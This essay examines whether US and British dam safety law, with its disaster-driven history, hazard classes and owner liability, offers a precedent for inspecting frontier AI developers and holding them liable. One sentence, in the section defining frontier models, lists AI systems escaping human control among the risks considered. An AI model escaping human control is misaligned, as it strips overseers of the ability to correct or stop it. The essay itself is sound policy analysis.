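# Dam safety law as a precedent for inspecting frontier AI and holding its developers liable

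## The argument from dam law to AI law

A dam is an artificial barrier that holds back water, or in some cases mine or farm waste, to store it or control its flow. The water behind it forms a reservoir. Most dams have a spillway, which lets floodwater pass without flowing over the dam's crest. Earthen dams are the most common kind in the United States, and water flowing over the top can quickly erode them. Seepage can also carry soil away from inside the dam until a hole forms. Either kind of erosion can cause a dam breach, the uncontrolled release of the reservoir's water through or over a failed dam.

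Many dam accidents stop short of a breach, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), the professional body of state regulators, asks journalists not to use the two terms interchangeably. In February 2017, the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California crumbled, and water began to erode the bedrock supporting the emergency spillway. The dam held, but officials ordered nearly 200,000 people downstream to leave, and the response and repairs cost about $1.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023).

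### Who owns dams and who lives below them

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) counts more than 92,000 dams in the United States in its Infrastructure Report Card chapter *Dams* (2025). Private owners hold 65.6% of the total, local governments 20%, states 7.4% and the federal government only 3.7%, according to *Dam Safety in the States* from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO). A private owner may be a company, or a neighbourhood association that keeps a dam so that its members have lakeside houses. According to ASDSO's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, the owner alone is responsible for the dam's safety, for liability and for the cost of upkeep. John Roche, who runs Maryland's dam permits division and is ASDSO's president, told ASCE in 2026 that a significant number of private owners lack the money either to repair their dams or to take them out of service.

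A dam's risk falls mostly on people downstream rather than on its owner. Many of them don't know there is a dam above them, and neither do some of the developers who built their houses. Regulators classify dams by hazard potential, meaning the harm a failure would do, regardless of the dam's condition or chance of failing. Nearly 17,000 American dams are in the high-hazard class, where a failure would probably kill someone. According to the Infrastructure Report Card, that class has grown by 20% since 2012, mostly because people keep building below existing dams.

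The rate of dam failure is hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service cites reports of more than 1,600 failures and roughly 3,500 casualties since the mid-1800s, but warns that these numbers are difficult to confirm. It also reports 270 failures between 2000 and 2020, while the Association of State Dam Safety Officials gives the same number for January 2010 to April 2020, which would nearly double the yearly rate.

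### Frontier models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines the term relative to the most advanced models in existence, so the frontier moves whenever somebody trains a better one. The risks it considers are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control.

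Legislators wanted a threshold that is easier to measure, so US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the heaviest state duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The best-known of these laws is California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems.

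A deployer is a person or company that puts a model to use. A bank that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model is a deployer, and it usually has no part in training the model. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it runs ChatGPT. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Such a model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can copy and run it.

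### Rules before harm, liability after it

Governments can step in before a dangerous activity has hurt anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies in high-risk industries usually need official permission to start, report to the government regularly, and follow safety rules while they operate. State officials classify dams, issue permits for them and inspect them, even if they have never leaked.

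Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues for compensation. It protects the public in advance only to the extent that the prospect of paying makes owners careful. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of strict liability, rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Stored water also has a long history in that category. ASDSO's *Ownership Responsibility and Liability* tells dam owners that the common law regards storing water as a hazardous activity.

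Inspection and liability overlap in practice, because a rule that legislators wrote for inspectors can also determine the outcome of a lawsuit. An analysis in Lawfare explains that when a defendant has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

Writers on AI disagree about how far liability can reduce its risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants legislators to assign liability clearly and make insurance compulsory, as they did for nuclear power. Insurers would then have a financial reason to study the risks and press for safer designs before anything went wrong. He does not claim that this could fully replace regulation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and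 that AI needs regulators with real powers. Dam law uses both approaches, since the same owner is subject to inspection and can be taken to court if the dam fails.

### How arguments from precedent work

An argument from regulatory precedent holds that because a rule worked in one field, it should be used in another. The argument assumes that the rule worked because the first field had certain features, and that the second field shares them. People who make the argument often leave this assumption out, and it is where most of the problems arise. A critic can show that the rule never achieved what people credit it with, or that the new field lacks something the rule depended on.

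Koessler and colleagues give an example of a safety rule that can be only partly applied to AI. US aviation guidance says that failures severe enough to prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A similar ceiling for AI would be useful only if someone could estimate the probability of such severe failures, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk ceilings to help decide which model capabilities are too dangerous, and then base decisions mainly on the capabilities, which are easier to test for.

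Precedents can also support the case against regulating AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, with older regulation that failed to prevent the harm it targeted or had unintended bad effects. Choosing only successful precedents makes regulation look more effective than it has been.

AI researchers seem to favour the comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the Cold War. It groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, security and rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The domestic group is the closest to dam law. Works in this group borrow the principle that an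 operator must show that its risks stay below a set limit. They also study nuclear liability regimes, which often direct all claims to the operator, cap total liability and require insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

The international proposals have fared worse. Many researchers have suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear activities worldwide, but most of the analyses that Hatz covers focus on why that model would not transfer. Nuclear material is tangible, while software is diffuse and changes fast. The agency has also had trouble enforcing its own rules, so the precedent is weaker than its supporters assumed, even for nuclear regulation. Some researchers then compared uranium to computer chips instead of software, since chips are physical objects with few suppliers. That analogy is stronger, but chips emit no radiation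 for a detector to pick up, and uranium offers no parallel to a developer releasing a model's trained weights. All these comparisons are also limited because the nuclear age happened only once, and nobody can rerun it without the treaty or the agency to see what difference they made.

Hatz still defends the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. She argues that it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps researchers avoid approaches that failed. One such approach was the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which on one reading the Soviet Union rejected because it would have cemented American dominance. She is right that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. But her defence is of little use to someone who wants to borrow a working rule. A proposal to inspect AI developers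 because inspection worked on dams depends on AI being like dams, at least in whatever made inspection work.

### Dams in the literature on AI

Nobody appears to have published an argument from dam safety law to AI regulation. Hatz's review does not mention dams. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, and calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel. The risk limits that Koessler and colleagues cite come from regulators of nuclear plants, ships, aircraft and spaceflight.

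Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched for precedents systematically in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*. They observed that researchers had mostly chosen their cases by intuition, and instead scored US federal agencies on five measures, including expertise, use of risk assessment and enforcement against powerful companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest by a wide margin. None of the sixteen agencies on their list of high scorers was included for its work on dam safety. Their method would probably have missed dam safety anyway, because it covered only federal agencies and the states regulate more than 70% of the country's dams.

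The silence is therefore weak evidence against the comparison. Among the differences that limit the nuclear analogy, Hatz lists that states controlled nuclear technology early on, while private companies dominate AI. Most dams are private, so in this respect they look closer to AI than nuclear weapons do. The silence does mean that the argument has no standard version, so anyone who wants to test it has to assemble it first.

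### The argument in four premises

1. Failures produced dam safety law.
2. That law made dams safer.
3. Frontier AI shares the features the law relies on: regulators can classify the hazard, close it down and inspect it, and victims can trace the harm to a cause and to an owner within reach.
4. AI regulation can follow the same order, with failure first and law second.

If all four are true, legislators can apply the instruments of dam law to frontier AI, and can wait until failures occur to learn how.

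California set up one of the earliest state programmes after the St. Francis Dam collapsed, and Congress acted after a string of failures in the 1970s. Premise 1 is that legislators acted because of such failures, not just after them, and shaped the rules around them. If so, dam law is a case of incident-driven regulation.

Premise 2 compares dams under the law with what would have happened to them without it. Fewer breaches and deaths would support it, as would evidence that inspectors found faults and got owners to fix them. But engineers getting better at their trade could also explain fewer breaches and deaths. According to *The study of past dam failures and incidents is essential*, a guide for dam engineers, their practices have largely grown out of studies of what went wrong, and the industry has circulated case studies since the late 1800s, decades before California's programme began.

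Premise 3 is really five claims.

| Feature | With a dam | What the premise says of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard regulators can classify | Engineers estimate whom and what a breach would flood | Regulators can rank models by the harm they could do |
| A power to close it down | Officials can have the reservoir lowered | Officials can have a model withdrawn, and its use then stops |
| Inspection | Engineers examine the structure and its records | Outside experts can find dangerous faults in a model or its developer's practices, as Illinois's audit law supposes |
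| A traceable cause | The floodwater came from a particular dam | Victims can connect an injury to a particular model |
| An owner within reach | The owner has a fixed structure on a known river | Courts can reach the developer, and it can pay |

Premise 3 may hold for only some of dam law's instruments. For example, if experts can inspect a model but officials cannot stop people from using it, the case for inspection carries over from dams but the case for a closure power does not.

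Premise 4 concerns timing. Someone could accept the other three premises and want all of dam law's instruments applied to AI, but still reject premise 4 because they think it reckless to wait for the equivalent of a breach. The premise assumes that early failures will be small enough to recover from and clear enough to learn from. California's legislators have so far acted on warnings. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 presents the bill as a much narrower successor to SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harms that experts had predicted. Brookings describes the approach as starting with transparency to build up evidence for later regulation. If premise 4 is right, that later regulation could wait until failures supplied the evidence.

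## How dam failures produced dam safety law

Dam law counts as incident-driven only if particular failures caused and shaped it. Dams fail fairly often, so almost any dam law follows some failure. A law's scope and what legislators were doing before the failure help separate cause from coincidence. If a new law covers exactly the sort of dam or owner that the old law missed, the failure probably shaped it. If legislators had ignored the subject for decades and then acted within months of a breach, the breach probably prompted the law. If a bill was already in progress, or legislators were regulating many other industries in the same years, the breach may have affected only when the law passed.

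### The first American laws

On 16 May 1874 the Mill River dam in western Massachusetts gave way and killed 139 people in the villages below. *Five Feet High and Rising* (Pierce, 2011) recounts that the mill owners who commissioned the dam had no engineering training. Engineers had proposed designs costing around $100,000, but the owners had budgeted $30,000, so they asked a railroad engineer for a cheaper design. In 1875 the state legislature required county commissioners to approve plans for new dams and to keep inspecting the dams after completion.

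The 1875 law introduced the approval of plans, but county commissioners had inspected dams before. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2024), they inspected the Mill River dam in 1867, at the company's request, and did not pass it. After the company spent up to $10,000 on improvements, the commissioners approved the dam, which limited the company's liability. The 1875 law made inspection compulsory but still left it to county commissioners.

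Sources disagree about which state passed the first dam safety law. The New England Historical Society's *The Mill River Flood of 1874 kills 139 people* credits Massachusetts and adds that neighbouring states copied its law. Rose, in *The Influence of Dam Failures on Dam Safety Laws in Pennsylvania*, credits a Pennsylvania law of 1913. The California Department of Water Resources' *Dams Within Jurisdiction of the State of California* (1979) describes California's 1929 programme as the first to give a state police power over design, construction and maintenance. The Massachusetts law is by far the earliest, so legislators in Pennsylvania already had a law to copy when the next disaster happened.

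On 31 May 1889 the South Fork Dam failed above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killing 2,209 people in what remains the deadliest dam failure in American history. The owner was a fishing and hunting club whose members included Andrew Carnegie and other Pittsburgh industrialists. The club had repaired the old canal dam after a washout, using whatever fill was available. It had lowered the crest so that two carriages could pass, and put screens across the spillway to keep its fish in. The dam had no working outlet, so nobody could lower the lake when heavy rain filled it.

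Engineering journals called for government oversight, but the legislature passed nothing. The survivors' lawsuits also failed, although the disaster later changed liability law. Rose attributes the legislature's inaction to the political influence of industrialists, some of whom had interests in newspapers, and to legislators' fear of holding back growth. His explanation is plausible, but he relies mostly on general histories of the period and doesn't identify a dam bill that the legislature considered and dropped.

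Pennsylvania acted only after a much smaller disaster. The Bayless paper company built a concrete dam above the town of Austin in 1909, and its owner pressed his engineer to save money. The engineer had wanted a wall running about 11 feet into the rock to block seepage, but he settled for 4 feet and gave up the valve that would have drained the reservoir. In January 1910, with the reservoir full, part of the dam slid, moving its crest about 31 inches downstream. The company dynamited a hole in the dam to let the water out. A consulting engineer then recommended a rock buttress, but the company instead patched the hole and nearly refilled the reservoir within a month. On 30 September 1911 the dam slid again and broke apart, killing 78 people.

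The stream at Austin was too small to count as navigable, so no public body had jurisdiction over the dam. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Austin (Bayless) Dam (Pennsylvania, 1911)*, the state's Water Supply Commission didn't know that the company had built it. The Water Obstructions Act of June 1913 gave Pennsylvania power over the design, construction and operation of dams. Judging by its content, the law looks like a response to the dam's failure, since it gave the state almost exactly the authority it had lacked at Austin.

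The timing is harder to interpret. In the 22 years between Johnstown and Austin, journalists had exposed the oil trust and the meatpackers, and government had begun to regulate several industries. Rose thinks this is why legislators treated the two failures differently. The dam bill still stalled at first because legislators were reluctant to burden the businesses that had helped elect them. According to a rumour that persists in the state's dam safety office, the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 revived the bill. The rumour is weak evidence, but Rose's broader point about the political climate stands. The Austin failure probably triggered the law, but it probably would not have led to one in 1889.

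The 1913 law gave officials authority, but later legislatures didn't give them enough money to use it. The Laurel Run Dam, near Johnstown, was built between 1915 and 1918, when the law was already in force. Engineers had known since 1943 that its spillway was too small. A 1973 account of the state's programme listed inadequate funding for staff and inspections among its most pressing problems. In 1977 a storm dropped up to 11.8 inches of rain in a day, water flowed over the dam, and the breach killed 40 people. The legislature replaced the 1913 law in 1978.

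### California and its exemptions

From 1915 California required dam builders to submit their plans to the State Engineer for approval, but the law set no penalty for ignoring him. In January 1916 floods in San Diego County destroyed Lower Otay Dam and washed out part of Sweetwater Dam. Rogers's *Brief Overview of Dam Safety Legislation in California* puts the deaths at 30 for Lower Otay and 8 for Sweetwater. In 1917 the legislature gave the State Engineer authority over dams more than 10 feet high or holding more than about 3 million gallons.

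Public anger over the 1916 floods helped the bill pass, but the floods were only part of the reason for the law. The state's Reclamation Board already thought the 1915 law too weak, and in August 1916 it published the results of a two-year study, according to the National Park Service's *St. Francis Dam (Site of)*. The board, which must have started the study before the floods, recommended that the state supervise planning, construction, maintenance and operation.

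One exception to the 1917 law was for cities with their own engineering departments, presumably because they seemed able to check their own work. Los Angeles had such a department under William Mulholland, a self-taught engineer whom the public admired for bringing water to the city through an aqueduct more than two hundred miles long. Nobody outside the city had the power to review his design for the St. Francis Dam in the 1920s. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* describes the 1917 law as a licensing law for civil engineers, but the Park Service cites the statute itself, which was a dam safety act.

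A reviewer would have had plenty to object to in Mulholland's work on the St. Francis Dam. He raised the planned height from 185 to 205 feet during construction without widening the base. Engineers already knew that water seeping under a concrete dam could push it upwards, but he put relief wells under only the middle 120 feet of a dam 661 feet long. A 1923 textbook recommended a geological report on dam sites, but he made only a short visit with a geology professor. On 12 March 1928 he inspected fresh leaks for about an hour and a half and left unconcerned. The dam failed just before midnight and killed roughly 425 people.

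According to the California Department of Water Resources, a coroner's jury concluded that nobody, however distinguished, should plan and build a large dam unless independent experts check the work. The law that took effect on 14 August 1929 ended the exemption for cities. It covered all non-federal dams that were taller than 25 feet or held more than about 16 million gallons. This size limit was higher than before, so the law no longer covered some small dams. The legislature gave the State Engineer $200,000 to examine every dam in the state within three years. Of the roughly 830 dams his staff inspected, a third were satisfactory, a third needed more investigation and a third needed repair.

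The St. Francis failure is the clearest case of incident-driven regulation in American dam law. The old law had a gap that let Mulholland build the dam without any outsider checking his design, and the new law closed it. Identifying that gap did not require knowing why the rock had moved. The National Park Service notes that the main state commission investigating the failure may have misidentified the geological cause. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, the commission's members were also mindful that Congress was considering the future Hoover Dam, and they played down evidence against concrete gravity dams.

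The next large failure was at the Baldwin Hills reservoir, which held drinking water in the middle of Los Angeles. In December 1963 its earthen dam began to leak, and about four hours later it split open. Five people died, and viewers watched the failure live on television. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Dam Failures Created California's 'Gold Standard' Safety Program* (2014) credits the failure with bringing offstream reservoirs, which store water away from a natural stream, under state supervision. The law extending supervision to them took effect in September 1965.

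Baldwin Hills was a regulated dam, although this account suggests otherwise. State officials had inspected and approved its design and construction. It also appears in the California Department of Water Resources' *Dams Within Jurisdiction of the State of California* (1965), which lists the dams that the state supervised at the start of that year, before the new law took effect. The failure was in the ground, which had settled along a fault. The 1965 law also extended supervision from the dam to the whole reservoir, a change that matches the cause of the failure better than the clause about offstream storage does.

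In February 1971 the embankment of the Lower San Fernando Dam partly collapsed in an earthquake, but no water escaped. State engineers had supervised the dam for four decades. Its builders had washed sandy soil into place with water, and the shaking made the loose sand behave like a liquid. The gap was in engineers' knowledge rather than in the law, and the state could address it with its existing powers. By 1975 the state had requested new earthquake analyses of 59 dams, and by 1983 owners and officials had re-examined 53 of them. Rogers reports that seven needed extensive alteration or replacement.

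### A federal law without money

Engineers had prepared a model law for the rest of the country before Congress took an interest in dam safety. In 1966 the United States Committee on Large Dams, a professional body, found that most states either lacked an adequate dam law or didn't properly support the one they had. It then circulated the model law, which drew largely on California's experience, for states to adopt.

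On 26 February 1972 a coal-waste dam owned by the Pittston Company failed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and killed 125 people. The survivors' lawsuit helped keep the disaster in the national news. In June the failure of another dam worsened a flood that killed more than 200 people at Rapid City, South Dakota. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Safety of Dams* (1972) records a hearing that July on a bill to give technical help to states that had laws for approving and inspecting dams. The federal departments opposed the bill. The Department of Agriculture objected that nobody knew the scope of the problem, and the White House budget office wanted to leave the matter to the states.

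Congress instead passed the National Dam Inspection Act, which President Nixon signed on 8 August 1972. The act required the Army to list the country's dams and inspect them. Nixon complained that Congress had acted hastily and set no priorities, and that the work might cost $100 million. Congress provided no money for the inspections and set no deadline for them.

The Army delivered its list in 1975. It contained 49,329 dams but none from ten states that didn't know how many they had. Alabama reported having no dams, although its governor mentioned in the same submission that one had just collapsed. The Army hadn't inspected any of the dams, citing a lack of money and its view that inspecting non-federal dams was the states' job.

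The 1972 act also exempted dams of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states. On 5 June 1976 the bureau's new Teton Dam, in Idaho, failed while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and 11 people died. Like St. Francis, Teton was exempt from the law in force when it failed, but removing the exemption would have made no difference because the Army had not inspected any dams.

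The Teton failure drew attention to the government's own dams. In April 1977 President Carter ordered federal agencies to review their practices and write common guidelines. The failure also led to the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act, which Congress passed in November 1978 and which allowed the bureau to modify its older dams for safety. According to Neil Parrett, an engineer who helped draft it, the bill looked set to fail until a retiring congressman traded his vote on another measure for its passage. The act would have forgiven loans to water districts in his constituency.

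Carter's staff also wanted to fund the inspections of non-federal dams that the 1972 act had authorised. In July 1977 a budget official refused and walked out of a meeting. The Laurel Run Dam failed on 20 July, and within about a week the budget office had agreed to pay. On 6 November the Kelly Barnes Dam collapsed above a Bible college in Toccoa Falls, Georgia, Carter's home state, and killed 39 people. Rosalynn Carter reached the site within hours. That week, the president's staff still gave him the option of taking the money back. On 2 December he ordered the Army to begin inspecting more than 9,000 high-hazard dams, with $15 million for the first year.

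The Laurel Run dam failure led to funding for the inspections before the Kelly Barnes dam failed, though people usually credit the Kelly Barnes failure with starting them. Both failures influenced policy partly because of Bruce Tschantz, a Tennessee engineering professor who was working in the White House. He had pushed for dam safety laws since the early 1970s, and his office had written up the options for inspections before either dam failed.

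The inspections also gave states a reason to legislate, because Carter offered to prioritise states whose governors agreed to work towards a proper safety programme of their own. In the 1980s a new federal office helped state officials form a national association, and by the early 1990s every state except Alabama had a dam safety law. Most of these states were responding to federal incentives rather than local disasters, and they had a model law based on what California had learned from its own failures.

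### Britain's two Reservoirs Acts

In March 1864 a new dam at Dale Dyke, near Sheffield, failed while the reservoir was filling and killed 244 people. A bill drafted the following year would have required an independent expert to approve reservoir plans and construction, but the government changed and the bill lapsed. Parliament passed no equivalent for 65 years.

In November 1925 the Eigiau Dam in North Wales failed, and its water overwhelmed the Coedty Dam downstream. The combined flood killed 16 people in the village of Dolgarrog. The British Dam Society states that this led Parliament to pass the Reservoirs (Safety Provisions) Act of 1930. The Act required owners of reservoirs above 5 million gallons to use qualified engineers for construction and to have an engineer from an official panel inspect the reservoir every ten years. The society's *Small Raised Reservoirs*, published in 2013,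 describes British reservoir law as "based on historic consequence".

The Reservoirs Act of 1975 fits that description less well, because no reservoir failure had killed anyone in Britain since the 1930 act came into force. The new act gave local authorities the job of checking that owners complied, which the 1930 act had not done, and required a supervising engineer to watch each reservoir between formal inspections. With no recent deaths, ministers were under less pressure to act quickly, and the government took until 1987 to bring the act fully into force.

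In August 2019 part of the Toddbrook dam in Derbyshire collapsed in heavy rain, but the rest held. Aberystwyth University's *Dam disasters of the 1920s made reservoirs safer* notes that Toddbrook complied with the law and had recently been inspected. The 1975 act was good at catching owners who skipped inspections, but Toddbrook's owner had not skipped any. Lewis, in *Reservoir safety reform in the context of the Toddbrook Reservoir incident*, calls the incident the catalyst for the current reform programme. He worked for the regulator at the time and took the supervising engineer's call from the dam.

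### When disasters change the law

| Failure | Deaths | Time to legal change | What changed | What remained uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill River, 1874 | 139 | About a year | Commissioners had to approve plans and inspect | The commissioners' own competence |
| Johnstown, 1889 | 2,209 | 24 years, and only after Austin | Nothing directly | Private dams on small streams |
| Austin, 1911 | 78 | 21 months | Pennsylvania gained power over design, construction and operation | Money for inspections |
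| Lower Otay and Sweetwater, 1916 | 38 | The following year | California's engineer gained real authority | Cities with their own engineers |
| Dolgarrog, 1925 | 16 | 4 years 9 months | Qualified engineers and ten-yearly inspections | Enforcement |
| St. Francis, 1928 | About 425 | 17 months | City dams came under the state | The ground around a reservoir |
| Baldwin Hills, 1963 | 5 | 21 months | Supervision of offstream storage and whole reservoirs | Little-understood earthquake weakness |
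| Buffalo Creek, 1972 | 125 | 5 months | The Army had to list and inspect dams | Funding, and the Bureau of Reclamation's dams |
| Teton, 1976 | 11 | 29 months | The bureau could modify older dams for safety | Non-federal dams |
| Kelly Barnes, 1977 | 39 | 26 days, by presidential order | Inspections began under the 1972 act | A duty to repair what inspectors found |

The number of deaths doesn't predict how quickly the law changed. Johnstown killed more people than all the other failures in the table combined, but had the least direct effect. Baldwin Hills killed five and led to a change in the law in less than two years. Faster laws weren't necessarily better either. Congress passed an act only five months after Buffalo Creek, but it had almost no effect until 1977. California took 17 months after St. Francis to pass a law that provided staff and money.

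Ten cases can't support a much stronger conclusion, especially since most were included because a law followed. The Congressional Research Service's rough count is more than 1,600 American dam failures since the mid-1800s. That is far more than the number of dam safety laws, so a failure usually doesn't lead to a new law.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden disaster that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event seldom changes policy by itself. It has more effect when it confirms an existing worry or comes soon after similar events. Somebody must also have a proposal ready, and politicians must be willing to take it up before the opportunity passes. Thomas Birkland tested related ideas in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing how Congress treated earthquakes, hurricanes, oil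 spills and nuclear accidents. He found that earthquakes led to more sustained work on policy than hurricanes did. His explanation was that organised scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake programmes, while no comparable group did so for hurricanes.

The events of 1977 fit Kingdon's account well. The Laurel Run and Kelly Barnes dams failed within four months of each other, Tschantz had already written up the options, and the president had a personal reason to care. Johnstown shows that a proposal isn't enough, because Pennsylvania's legislature was unwilling to act even though engineers were asking for a law and Massachusetts had one it could have copied. The account's weakness is that historians tend to infer that politicians were ready from the fact that they passed a law, so it explains Johnstown and Austin much better than it could have predicted them.

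On this record, premise 1 is true of several important dam laws but not of dam law in general. Failures shaped the contents of California's 1929 law and Pennsylvania's 1913 law, and led to funding for the federal inspections. They don't explain the British act of 1975 or most of the state laws of the 1980s, which officials and engineers promoted without waiting for a dam to fail in each place. Even the laws prompted by failures used earlier ideas. California's Reclamation Board had recommended state supervision of dams, including their maintenance and operation, in 1916, twelve years before the St. Francis Dam failed.

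## Classifying dams and AI models by the harm a failure would do

American regulators sort dams into three classes of hazard potential. The Army Corps of Engineers wrote the original version of this system in 1979 to decide which dams to inspect first in the federal inspections that President Carter had ordered. Other agencies adapted it. Some labelled their classes A, B and C, others used the same letters in reverse, and definitions of the top class allowed for anything from no deaths to ten. In 1998 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a common system in *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety*, and most agencies now use it.

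| Hazard potential | Deaths if the dam fails | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None expected | Small, and mostly the owner's |
| Significant | None expected | Economic or environmental damage, or disruption of essential services |
| High | One or more probable | Possible, but not needed for this class |

FEMA counts only incremental harm, which is harm that would not have happened if the dam had held. This harm can be hard to estimate even after a failure. The 1972 flood at Rapid City killed 236 people, about 165 of them downstream of the Canyon Lake Dam. In *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure*, Graham (1999) attributed 33 of those deaths to the dam's failure. He assumed that a fifth of the people who died downstream would have lived if the dam had held, but concedes that nobody will ever know the real number.

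The guidelines don't count the occasional hiker or angler who might be in the water's path, since any dam could kill somebody that way. Evacuation plans don't lower a dam's class, because a plan shouldn't substitute for building and maintaining the dam well. The class also depends on the worst realistic failure. If water from a breach would stay within the river channel on a dry day but would probably drown someone during a flood, the dam is high-hazard.

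A dam's hazard rating does not depend on its condition, so a high-hazard dam may be in excellent repair.

### What the national inventory counts

The Corps keeps the National Inventory of Dams. According to FEMA, a dam of any size belongs in it if its hazard potential is high or significant. Low-hazard dams qualify only by size. They typically need to be at least 25 feet high and hold more than 15 acre-feet of water, or be more than 6 feet high and hold at least 50 acre-feet. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.)

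In 2025 the inventory had 16,746 high-hazard dams, and 2,522 of them, about 15%, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition, according to ASDSO. *Dam Failure Inundation Explorer*, one person's analysis of the 2026 inventory, gives slightly higher figures of 16,805 and 2,637. States regulate 13,421 high-hazard dams, up from 9,525 in 2005. ASDSO lists 4,770 of the 13,421 as satisfactory, 4,663 as fair, 2,027 as poor and 407 as unsatisfactory. The other 1,554 have no rating, so the true number of dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition is probably higher than the official one.

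### From a modelled breach to a count of people

The owner's engineer usually does the dam breach analysis, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Guidance for Completing a Dam Breach Analysis for Small Ponds and Dams* (2018), a working draft, describes the method in detail.

For a full analysis, the engineer models a breach in five situations: a dry day, a 100-year storm, a storm that fills the reservoir to the brim, half the probable maximum flood, and the full probable maximum flood. The engineer uses formulas based on past failures to work out how wide the breach would be and how quickly it would open, then calculates the peak flow. A hydraulic model estimates the water's depth and speed at each house and road downstream. The engineer then runs the four flood cases again with the dam intact. The difference between the two sets of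 results is the harm that the dam's failure would add.

The engineer maps the area that would flood and counts the people in it who would be in danger if nobody left, including drivers. Maryland calls this number the population at risk, and it often decides the dam's class. The state can override the count if it seems obvious that someone would die, for example because a house stands immediately below the dam. It can also raise the class if a failure would cause widespread economic losses that the owner could not afford to repair.

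If a dam is under 20 feet high, the engineer can sometimes skip the modelling by showing that every building downstream is at least as far above the stream bed as the dam is tall. The engineer must also count houses that current zoning would allow but nobody has built yet.

Mapping the area at risk works for dams because floodwater follows the valley and loses force as it travels. Graham had data on where victims died for 16 of the 23 fatal U.S. dam failures between 1960 and 1998. In those 16, more than 99% of the victims died within 15 miles of the dam, and half died within 3 miles.

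Predicting how many people would die is much harder than predicting where the water would go. The Teton failure endangered about 25,000 people and killed 11, after 75 minutes' warning. The Laurel Run failure endangered about 150 and killed 40, with no warning. Maryland relies on the population at risk partly because estimating deaths requires many more assumptions.

### How a dam changes class without changing

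A low-hazard dam can become a high-hazard one, even if the dam itself hasn't changed, when someone builds houses in the area that a breach would flood. Engineers call this hazard creep. It can be very expensive for the owner, because a dam in a higher class usually needs a larger spillway.

Western Dam Engineering (2016), a technical newsletter, gives the example of a small irrigation dam that farmers built in open country. As a low-hazard dam, it needs a spillway that can pass 1,000 cubic feet of water per second. After houses go up downstream, it has to pass 10,000. The flow over a simple spillway is

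Q = C × L × H^1.5

where Q is the flow, L is the length of the spillway's crest, H is the depth of water above the crest, and C is a coefficient that depends on the spillway's shape. With C at 3.0 and H at 5 feet, the crest has to grow from about 30 feet to nearly 300. Many owners could not afford that, and might have to store less water or give up the dam.

Dam regulators generally have no control over what people build downstream. An Iowa rule makes the dam's owner bear the risk of future upgrade costs, and requires anyone choosing a dam site to consider how land use below it may change (Iowa Legislature, 2025). *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)*, a guide for engineers, suggests that states could make housebuilders share the upgrade costs. That seems fairer, since the housebuilder created the new danger and profits from it.

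Hazard classes also go out of date if nobody checks them. FEMA recommends reviewing them at every scheduled inspection, or at least every five years. The Massachusetts Department of Conservation and Recreation's *Public Safety Notice Regarding Hazard Creep* tells owners to hire an engineer to review the class at least every ten years. Ka Loko Dam in Hawaii was still classed as low-hazard when it failed in 2006 and killed seven people.

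### Hazard and risk

Risk, unlike hazard potential, also depends on how likely a failure is. Suppose a dam would breach in any flood above a certain size, such a flood has a 1 in 200 (0.005) chance of happening each year, and the breach would kill ten people. The dam has a 0.995 chance of surviving one year and, if the years are independent, a 0.995^50, or about 0.78, chance of surviving 50 years. It therefore has about a 22% chance of failing within 50 years. The expected loss of life is 0.005 × 10, or 0.05 deaths a year.

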